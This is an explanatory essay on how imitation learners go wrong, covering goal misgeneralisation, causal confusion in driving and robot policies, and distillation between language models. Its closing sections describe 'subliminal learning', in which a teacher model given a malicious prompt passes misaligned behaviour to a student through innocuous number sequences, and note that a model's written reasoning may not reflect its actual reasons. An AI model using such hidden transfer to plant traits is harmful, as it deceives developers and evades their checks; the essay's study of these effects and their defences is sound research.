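Shah and colleagues describe the general problem using two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well in training but behave differently in some later situation. Which one training produces depends on chance and on the learning method's tendency to find some solutions more readily than others (its inductive biases). Here, the bias probably favoured following, because the agent learned to follow before it learned to remember, and its designers had also trained it to keep track of where the demonstrator was.

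This may also explain why the penalties made no difference. In training, a penalty never meant that the demonstrator was wrong. The agent would have lost points when it strayed into a wrong sphere on its own, and the best response was to return to the demonstrator or to the route it remembered.

This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues define it as a failure in which an agent in a new situation has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that was also consistent with its training. "Goal" here only describes behaviour, so the agent need not represent the goal internally or want anything. The failure can occur even when the reward is correct, as with the sphere agent, which earned points only for visiting spheres in the right order and never for following.

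An agent that follows a wrong demonstrator can still be competent. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent following an anti-expert still steered round obstacles and kept up with its partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

"Goal misgeneralisation" seems the right description of the sphere agent's failure, because the agent needed no new skill to stop entering spheres, and stopping would have saved it most of the points it lost. The failure may also be partly a lack of skill at exploring, since the agent had never learned to find the order without a demonstrator. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it good at it, but they don't report trying this with the sphere agent, so it may not have been capable of the intended goal.

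### Why competence makes the failure costlier

The first sphere always earns a point, but an agent that follows the anti-expert perfectly loses a point on every sphere after that, so better navigation lowers its score by taking it to more of them. An agent with time to enter 20 spheres ends with 1 − 19 = −18. A slower agent that reaches only 10 ends with 1 − 9 = −8, and one that gets stuck before reaching any ends with 0.

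Shah and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to much more powerful systems, where competent pursuit of the wrong goal could be catastrophic. Their examples of catastrophe are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that they designed many of their experiments to produce the failure, so these experiments reveal little about how common it is. The sphere agent is more persuasive evidence because its designers were trying to build a good observer, and the failure was a side effect.

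### Training with unreliable demonstrators

Bhoopchand and colleagues called the failure "unsurprising", since the agent had trained only with near-perfect demonstrators. They proposed training it with varied demonstrators, including noisy ones and ones with different goals. They expected it would then learn selective copying, which means deciding when and whom to copy.

The 20-sphere example shows what such training would reward. Suppose that one demonstrator in ten is an anti-expert, and compare three imaginary agents.

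| Agent's behaviour | Score with a reliable demonstrator | Score with an anti-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 20 | −18 | 16.2 |
| Stops after the first penalty | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Works out the order from three penalties | 20 | 14 | 19.4 |

Selective copying scores higher, but an agent that always follows already gets more than 80% of the best average. The incentive to improve is therefore modest and comes from only a tenth of the episodes. If half the demonstrators were anti-experts, the averages would be 1, 10 and 17, and the incentive would be much stronger. But following, which is how the agent got its first points, would then earn almost nothing. Training might have to begin with reliable demonstrators and add bad ones later.

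The best evidence that variety can help comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Shah and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that agents trained with the coin there learn to run to the end, and typically ignore the coin if it is somewhere else. When the researchers made the coin invisible, these agents earned almost the same reward, so they had been touching it only by accident. Agents trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of the level went for it wherever it was.

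A demonstrator's reliability is harder to vary usefully than a coin's position, because an agent can see where a coin is but has to infer whether a demonstrator is right. Borsa and colleagues tested a simple case with two fruits placed at random positions. One was worth +1 to the observer and −1 to the demonstrator, and the other the reverse. Only the demonstrator knew which was which. An observer with memory learned to see which fruit the demonstrator was heading for and go to the other one.

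So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce followers. But this demonstrator was always opposed to the observer, just as the sphere agent's demonstrator was always right. The observer could succeed with the fixed rule "do the opposite", which would presumably fail with a helpful demonstrator. To learn selective copying, it would need to encounter both kinds and be able to tell them apart. Borsa and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary, and left open how good a demonstrator must be and how closely its interests must match the observer's.

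Neither Shah and colleagues nor Bhoopchand and colleagues report retraining the sphere agent with varied demonstrators, so the remedy is a reasonable proposal that nobody has shown to work on the original failure.

### Choosing whom to copy

Engineers can build selective copying into an agent rather than hope it emerges from varied training. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* for a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The learning agent sees other agents' choices but not their rewards. Some of those agents may be experts, while others may choose at random, have different goals or be misleading.

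The observer estimates each agent's policy and compares it with the policy that its own experience supports. The usual measure of the difference between a policy π and a reference policy p₀ is

D = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/p₀(a)]

Suppose there are two options, A and B, and the observer's own results favour A with probability 0.7. One neighbour chooses A 90% of the time, which gives D ≈ 0.12. Another chooses B 90% of the time, which gives D ≈ 0.79. The observer should trust the first neighbour more, because its choices better match the observer's own results.

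Early on, the observer has too little experience for this comparison to be reliable. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore also consider how consistent each agent's choices are, because an agent choosing at random is unlikely to be worth copying. A consistency check can't expose an anti-expert, whose choices may be perfectly consistent, so the observer still has to rely on its own rewards to guard against one.

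Mirzaei and colleagues proved that their method eventually reaches the best policy. They also report that its regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, grows only logarithmically with the number of choices. In their simulations, the observer picked out useful agents even when others were random or poor, and benefited from some non-experts. But a bandit task is much simpler than a world of spheres and obstacles. Each choice brings an immediate reward and leaves the next choice unchanged, so a demonstrator is unusually easy to check.

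An observer can also decide whether to watch by inferring what the other agent wants and knows. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) models this and compares the model with people playing a treasure hunt. Each player had to reach one of three chests, some behind barriers. A player needed an amulet to pass a barrier, and didn't know which of several wizards had it. Another character knew, but was not necessarily after the same chest. At every turn, the player could move or, for a smaller penalty, watch the other character take one step.

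The model works out which goals fit the other character's movements so far, and simulates what that character would do next under each of them. It watches only if

U(watch) > U(act)

where U(watch) is minus the expected cost of watching for the best number of steps and then finishing the route, and U(act) is minus the expected cost of exploring alone.

Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people and excluded 16 who finished with negative scores. Across 54 scenes, the number of steps people watched correlated strongly with the model's prediction (r = 0.83). People used 77.4 points per game on average, compared with 76.7 for the model. A version of the model that assumed the other character always shared the player's goal used 83.7, because it watched too much. In one scene, people stopped watching after about four steps, once they saw that the character was heading for a chest that would give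 them no useful information.

This is selective copying, but only in the sense of ignoring irrelevant demonstrators. The players knew that the other character was an expert, and it never tried to mislead them. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people or the model would do with an anti-expert.

An agent that infers a demonstrator's goal can go wrong in the same way as one that follows the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Both times, she took a non-stop night flight over alternatives with one stop. Alice actually scores a flight at −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night, but weights of +1, −5 and +2 predict her two choices equally well. If the options were then a non-stop day flight for 5 units and a non-stop night flight for 9, Alice would score them −5 and −12 and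 take the day flight. The assistant would score them 5 and 11 and book the night flight.

Even language models, which are far more capable than the sphere agent, may misjudge when to learn from others. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) tested several models on a bandit task, and agents that could learn from others did worse than agents working alone. Copying reduced exploration, and some agents had trouble managing their allowance of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Agents based on the model Qwen completed a choice in only 81% of rounds when learning socially, compared with 98% alone. Remedies for these two problems helped but did not reliably close the gap. For example, when the researchers forced agents to explore independently, Qwen's social learners improved but stayed slightly behind its solo learners.

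### What varied demonstrators cannot cover

Even if varied training made the sphere agent selective, the agent would have learned to detect only certain kinds of bad demonstrator. If every demonstrator in training was either right or wrong for a whole episode, the agent could learn to trust any demonstrator whose first few spheres earned points. A demonstrator that began correctly and switched later, as in the episode described above, might still mislead it. The designers could add demonstrators that switch, but they would have to think of it first. Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with varied training, because many features of the world stay fixed during training without anyone noticing. They give the absence of a pandemic as an example.

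They also suggest training several networks, or otherwise keeping track of every rule that fits the training, and handing the decision to a person when the rules call for different actions. "Follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in order" would call for different actions soon after the anti-expert's first mistake. But if all the networks trained with perfect demonstrators, they might all have learned to follow the partner, and would then choose the same wrong action. An agent that considered every possible rule might ask for help constantly.

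Selective copying also depends on finding out in time that the demonstrator was wrong. The agent immediately loses one point for a wrong sphere, but Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that their method assumes short episodes in which nothing is irreversible. A robot that copies a demonstrator through a fire door may get its first penalty when it is too late to turn back. Training by behaviour cloning alone is worse, because it gives the policy no penalty to learn from.

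## Why can an agent copy every action correctly and still learn the wrong rule?

The anti-expert misled the sphere agent by going to the wrong places, but behaviour cloning can fail even when the demonstrator does everything right. Suppose the lamp above the latched door always turned green after about ten seconds. A cloned robot could then match every recorded action by waiting ten seconds and lifting the latch, without ever responding to the lamp. Nobody would notice the mistake until the lamp took longer to change.

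There is also an older and simpler explanation for the failures of cloned policies, which is that small mistakes add up.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose a cloned policy has a 0.01 chance of choosing the wrong action at each step, as long as it stays in situations the demonstrator encountered. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, it will make an average of one mistake per 100 steps. But one mistake can lead to another, as with the robot that stopped short of the latch. If the policy never returns to familiar situations, every later step may be wrong too.

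| Steps in a run | Wrong steps if it always recovers | Wrong steps if it never recovers | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

The last column comes from a classical result that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

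J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, π* is the demonstrator's policy, T is the number of steps, and ε is the agent's chance of a mistake in situations the demonstrator encounters. Doubling the length of a run can therefore quadruple the extra cost, as it nearly does between the first two rows of the table. At 100 steps the bound equals the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is only an upper limit, but in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

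Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy and repeat.

If the final policy has a mistake rate of ε in the situations it reaches by itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 2, the limit for 100 steps with ε = 0.01 is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, instead of 100. But if one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

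One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps from a human expert, because the laps were similar and none showed how to recover from the edge. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings did not show what to do when right next to an obstacle. DAgger fixed this too, but it needs an expert who can keep answering questions.

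### A better guarantee for plain cloning

The T² in the bound suggests that plain cloning is inherently bad at long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual method of maximising the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). For their simplest result, they assumed that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, that its policy is one of the |Π| policies the network can represent, and that the network uses the same weights at every step. After n demonstrations, the policy's expected shortfall in reward is then at most about

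R log|Π| / n

where R is the most reward that a run can earn. The length of the run does not appear. To survive training, a wrong policy has to match the demonstrator at every step of every recorded run, and longer runs give it more chances to be caught. A policy that passes is therefore unlikely to depart from the demonstrator anywhere in a new run, and if it does, it can lose no more than R.

If every step can earn a point, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². For a 100-step run, the same guarantee then requires a hundredth as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these assumptions, querying the expert as DAgger does cannot in general improve on plain cloning. They ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, putting the rewards on a common scale, and found that the shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly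 as the runs got longer.

The old bound is still correct. It takes the mistake rate as given, while the new one describes how mistakes become rarer with more demonstrations. The kart's very simple linear controller may have been unable to represent the human's steering, however many laps it was trained on. Foster and colleagues expect that querying an expert often helps in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. Their guarantee applies only to the world in which the demonstrator acted, so it doesn't cover changes such as moving the camera.

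### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described a failure in which giving the learner more information makes it worse. In their example, two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one that cannot see the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on.

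An invented example shows why training favours the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, including ten stops of 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 mistakes and matches the driver in 98% of frames. If the network can spot pedestrians correctly in only 95% of frames, watching the light gives a lower training error than watching the road. It also does better on recordings held back for testing, because the light is usually on when the driver brakes there too. But when the network drives, the light is off at the start, so the car doesn't brake and the light stays off. The car never stops for anyone, even though its rule matched the driver in 98% of the recorded frames.

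de Haan and colleagues called this "causal misidentification", now usually known as causal confusion. The imitator mistakes something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause. They tested for it by showing policies the expert's previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of an Atari screen. They compared these with identical policies that had the same demonstrations but not the extra number. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those that saw the previous action nevertheless earned less reward, and either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, they were better than the others at predicting the expert and worse at playing the game.

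Statistics on the recordings could not reliably pick out the true causes of the expert's actions. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The expert's previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next one, which was more than one of the two true causes (0.38 bits) and less than the other (0.71 bits).

### Finding the cause by experiment

Since the recordings couldn't settle the matter, de Haan and colleagues used experiments. They first trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs by blanking out inputs at random. They then let it act with different subsets, recorded the total reward of each run, and used linear regression to estimate how much each input helped or hurt. In the car example, runs that included the light as an input would tend to go badly, so the method would blank it out. They needed the regression because there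 were too many subsets to try them all. They compressed each Pong screen to 30 numbers, which gives about a billion possible subsets.

In the valley task and with a simulated hopping robot, the method found the true causes and nearly closed the gap in reward after tens of runs. It also helped in all three Atari games tested. However, these trial runs need a reward for the task, and cloning is appealing largely because it doesn't need one. In another version, the expert answers questions about the situations where the subsets disagree most. This version beat DAgger with far fewer questions in the two simpler tasks but did not work in the Atari games.

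The method works best if causes and irrelevant features are separate inputs. When the researchers mixed the valley task's inputs so that each number combined all the original ones, rewards fell. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that strict separation is unnecessary. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one hand to the other, with six irrelevant cubes always on the table. When they removed the irrelevant cubes, an ordinary cloned policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. A policy whose inputs they had selected using trial runs still succeeded 82% of the time. An ordinary policy trained on new demonstrations with varying numbers of irrelevant cubes succeeded 91% of the time.

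### Cars that stay stopped

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong et al., 2026) lists the inertia problem as a well-known form of causal confusion. A driving policy that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. This is easy to learn from ordinary driving. If a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the recording has 300 frames in which the stationary car stays still and one in which it moves off. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay" is right in more than 99% of them, but a car that follows it will stay stopped when the light turns green.

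In the copycat problem, a policy that can see recent observations learns to repeat its last action. People act smoothly, so what they did a tenth of a second ago predicts their next action well. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with policies that drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce their figures. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out driving with less error than one that couldn't (0.83 against 0.99). But when the policies drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and needed an average of 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3.

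Guo and colleagues found a related problem when training a small module to correct a large robot model. If the large model would move the gripper 5 millimetres and a human operator moves it 7, the module should learn to add 2. But if the module receives the large model's action as an input, it can instead try to predict the full 7 from the camera images and subtract the 5. They proved that training the module this way amounts to cloning the operator from scratch, which discards what the large model has learned. They therefore removed the large model's action from the module's inputs. With two hours of human data, success at plugging in a connector rose from 10% to 53%.

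### Robots that ignore their instructions

Large robot models are supposed to act mainly on the instructions they are given. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

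The researchers traced this to the way people assemble such collections. Each part tends to have its own camera positions and its own tasks, so the look of the scene gives away the task. They measured the link between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large parts that share no tasks and no viewpoints, it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the parts, measured in bits. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has two equally common tasks, two equally common viewpoints and every combination of them, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5.

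They then trained a real arm on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the arm did the instructed task in only 20% of trials and often did the task it had seen from that viewpoint instead. Adding demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour. In these added examples, the viewpoint did not indicate which task to do. In a simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own set, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

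Models trained on the same data can differ in whether they learn the shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, again showing each task from a different viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, the model π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials and its successor, π0.5, in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the instructed one in only 10% of trials.

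Gerigk and colleagues also developed a training method called task scrubbing. An extra network learns to predict the task from the model's visual features, while training keeps changing those features to make the predictions fail. The visual features become an unstable guide to the task, so the model relies more on the instruction. Task scrubbing cut π0's wrong-task attempts from 99% to 0 and raised its success with swapped viewpoints from 0 to 48%. It also worked on a real robot that had learned to use the colour of the cup and the background to choose where to put the cup. With π0.5, however, it failed in one of three training runs and made the model worse at the original combinations. The researchers chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by how well it worked on the swapped combinations, so these results may overstate how well the method works. An engineer who doesn't know which shortcut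 to look for couldn't tune it this way.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more demonstrations help. The robot had to put a named object into a named container. In separate trials, the researchers held a distracting object near its wrist camera or made its gripper close on nothing. Each percentage in the table is based on 50 trials.

| Training | Task success | Went for the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
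|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| 500, without the wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| 500, plus targeted data | 84% | 20% | 24% |

In successful demonstrations, a lift always follows a grasp, so a robot cannot learn from them whether to lift when its gripper has closed or only when the gripper is holding something. Doubling the number of these demonstrations hardly changed the robot's behaviour. Liu and colleagues improved it with targeted data, which included images with added distractors, more detailed instructions, and pieces of random or failed movement labelled with what the robot was actually doing. They kept the amount of training the same, so the improvement came from the kind of data.

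Removing an input is a good solution only if that input contains nothing useful. Like covering the dashboard, removing the robot's wrist camera helped against distractors, but the robot then picked the right object only 48% of the time, down from 88%.

### Mistaken causes or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, blame feedback and reject the causal explanation. They point out that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could see everything that influenced the expert, so plain cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert's policy. In their account, a policy that brakes by mistake then receives its own recent braking as input, which makes it brake again, and each repetition takes it further from anything the expert did.

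On their account, if the network can represent the expert's policy, engineers should collect more data. They found that plain cloning did very well on several standard benchmarks for this reason, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy. If the network can't represent the policy, it will always make some mistakes, and the remedy depends on whether the expert ever visits the situations they lead to. If the learner reaches no situation more than C times as often as the expert, plain cloning does worse than the expert by at most TCuε. For C = 5 and u = 1, that is 5 instead of 100 in our 100-step example. Engineers can reduce this gap further by using a simulator to see where the learner goes, then giving more weight in training to recordings of similar situations. If the expert never visits some of the situations the learner reaches, someone has to ask the expert what to do in them,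 as in DAgger.

Much of this dispute is about what to call the problem. De Haan and colleagues also say that relying on the wrong feature does no harm until the situations change, and both groups would expect the car to go wrong by relying on its brake light. More data would help only if the demonstrations contain situations in which the competing rules call for different actions. The invented driving record has 20 such frames in every thousand. Spencer and colleagues are right about this case, because with enough of those frames, and a network that gets good at spotting pedestrians, watching the road would eventually give the lower training error. But the first two tasks that Xing and colleagues gave their arm contained no such situations. Each instruction always came with the same viewpoint, so more recordings of the same kind would have fitted both rules equally well. The same ambiguity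 produces goal misgeneralisation, except that here it is about which cue the agent uses rather than which goal it pursues.

More data is also no cure if the recordings leave out something that affected the demonstrator's actions, as Spencer and colleagues acknowledge. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of a program that learns to set air fares from past prices. The airline's experts knew about holidays and other events that the data don't mention. Actual fares also moved with operating costs that the experts didn't know when they set their profit margins. With unlimited data, cloning would arrive at

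E[aₜ | hₜ] = π_h(hₜ) + E[noiseₜ | hₜ]

where aₜ is the recorded fare, hₜ is the recorded history, and π_h(hₜ) is the best estimate of the experts' own choice from that history. The last term is the part of the cost fluctuations that the history happens to predict. Cloning treats it as if the experts had intended it, and more data only makes the program surer of it.

Shao and colleagues remove this term by assuming that the fluctuations die out within a known number of steps. History older than that can't be correlated with the current fluctuation, so they use it to separate the experts' choices from the noise. The program still has to infer from earlier fares that a holiday is coming, and it can't do that if the experts hadn't yet begun to raise them.

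## What passes from one language model to another trained on its output?

The air-fare program learned from records that left out part of what the experts knew. Similarly, when a language model trains on another model's text, that text leaves out whatever led the other model to write it.

Engineers call this distillation, in which a student model is trained on text that a teacher model produced. It is behaviour cloning applied to writing. The situation is the text so far, the action is the teacher's next token, and training makes the student more likely to produce that token. If the teacher wrote "The capital of France is Paris", the student learns to put "Paris" after the first five words.

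A language model trained on another's output copies that model's behaviour, but this is only loosely like watching. The student shares no environment with the teacher and doesn't choose what to look at. It also has no correspondence problem, because the text already consists of actions it can take. Like the cloned robots, though, it gets a record of what the teacher did without the teacher's reasons, which can include private instructions that don't appear in the text.

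### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

In early 2023, several groups reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim using student models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. They trained these on up to 150 million tokens of public data, made up of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and other examples of its answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

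The students did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | Student with 7 billion weights | Student with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix made the students less accurate, but it taught them ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, the student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview and a confident list, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Training on ChatGPT's output also made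 the students' text less toxic.

Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training on vast amounts of text, and that a little further training mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. They also warn that training a model to give answers that go beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess. ChatGPT's confident tone was appropriate when it had the knowledge to answer, but the student couldn't learn this condition from the text, because the text doesn't show what knowledge ChatGPT had.

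The last row of the table shows that distillation could teach a narrow skill even in 2023. The crowd workers were also easy to impress, since most were not experts in what they were rating. So the experiment is better evidence about small student models and broad imitation than about distillation in general.

### Learning from written reasoning

Later student models gained more than style. Reasoning models write out long working, including false starts and checks, before they answer, and other models can train on it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a student with 32 billion weights on 17,000 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 44.6%.

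This result is compatible with the earlier one. The student was larger and already good at mathematics, scoring 84.8% on an easier test before the training. Li and colleagues suggest that it learned to organise its work rather than learning new facts.

To find out what mattered in the examples, they trained copies of the student on 4,618 pieces of correct reasoning from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on damaged versions of those pieces, and on the same number of examples that ended in wrong answers. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

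| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct reasoning | 66.3% |
| Reasoning that reached a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final explanation | 49.5% |

Training on wrong answers did little harm, perhaps because an argument with one mistake can still show how to reason well. But shuffling the steps in the examples eliminated the gain. When Li and colleagues deleted 67% of the steps, the student used expressions such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, yet scored lower. It had copied the style of careful reasoning, much as the 2023 students had copied ChatGPT's tone.

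The examples with every step deleted still contained a correct, fully explained solution. Li and colleagues concluded that the student also needed to see how the teacher dealt with errors and dead ends. The racing kart's demonstrations similarly lacked examples of dealing with errors.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired problems with reasoning about different problems. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning came from a standard search program that listed the squares it examined, so a checker could verify every step. One network was trained on 500,000 mazes, each with its own search record and a correct path. Another was trained on the same mazes and paths, but with the search records swapped between mazes.

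The network with swapped records solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for the one with matching records and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. On a different type of maze, the first network solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one with matching records. Yet the network with swapped records never wrote a search record that was valid for the maze it was solving.

So the records helped without teaching the network to carry out the search they described. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning, because swapping only some of the records lowered accuracy and swapping all of them restored it. Consistency may also explain the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues, because shuffling breaks up the order within each example, while a swapped record is still an orderly search. The extra text may simply give the network more computation before it answers,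 but the experiment doesn't show this.

### Is imitated reasoning still reasoning?

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a model that imitates reasoning can actually reason. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. In their view, a model that imitates thinking out loud can do this because it builds on its own text and sometimes corrects itself. Children also learn to reason partly by imitating others, they note, and adults often use shortcuts whose principles they don't fully understand. They accept that the models' reasoning is brittle because the models lack common sense and direct experience of the world.

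Kempt and Lavie discuss an objection from Felin and Holweg, who argue that reasoning requires causal expectations about the world and that finding statistical patterns in text can't supply these. Kempt and Lavie answer that a process can differ from human reasoning without being worse at the task. This is convincing as far as results go. If a student model solves new problems, it seems odd to say it isn't reasoning just because it learned by imitation.

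The swapped network solved most of the mazes while writing steps that had nothing to do with them, so it can't have found the paths through the reasoning it wrote down. A student may therefore reason well but produce written reasoning that only copies the form of the teacher's. Anyone who reads it to learn the student's reasons could be badly misled.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In these experiments, the student acquired less than its output suggested. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Subliminal Learning*, where a student acquired a trait that its training text never mentioned. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeated it with open models:

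1. Give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything except such numbers and the marks between them.
4. Train a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
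5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The language model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

The method also works with other kinds of text. Cloud and colleagues found transfer through computer code and written mathematical reasoning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new tasks, though its strength varied widely. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu had a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrase ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up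 to 19 percentage points, and the preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend, could pass in the same way as a harmless fondness for wolves. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with a malicious system prompt write number sequences. After training on them, the student gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time. Liu and colleagues cut this to 6.45% by monitoring the student's answers to a set of probe questions during training and penalising any drift towards the trait. But they built the probe from the teacher's malicious prompt, so this defence requires knowing which trait to look for.

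### Why one step is enough in theory

Transfer works mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about a single training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested that argument in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

A simple version goes as follows. The teacher and student begin with identical weights. The teacher then takes one small step in the direction that strengthens some trait fastest, which changes its weights by d. On an unrelated input, such as a request for random numbers, its output changes by about Jd, where J lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. The student now takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights change by

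ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows whether the student has moved in the same direction:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If that change affected the output at all, the student moves at least partly in the same direction, which strengthens the trait.

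Suppose the teacher and student each have two weights. The teacher's weights change by (3, 1) in some tiny unit, and the output's sensitivities to the weights are (1, 2). The output then changes by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and the student's step is proportional to 5 × (1, 2) = (5, 10). Multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results gives 3 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 25. This is positive, so the student moved partly in the teacher's direction, even though the student moved mostly along the second weight and the teacher mostly along the first.

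The input can be unrelated to the trait, but the student and teacher must start with the same weights. A student with different starting weights has different sensitivities, so the formula no longer contains the square and its result could be positive or negative.

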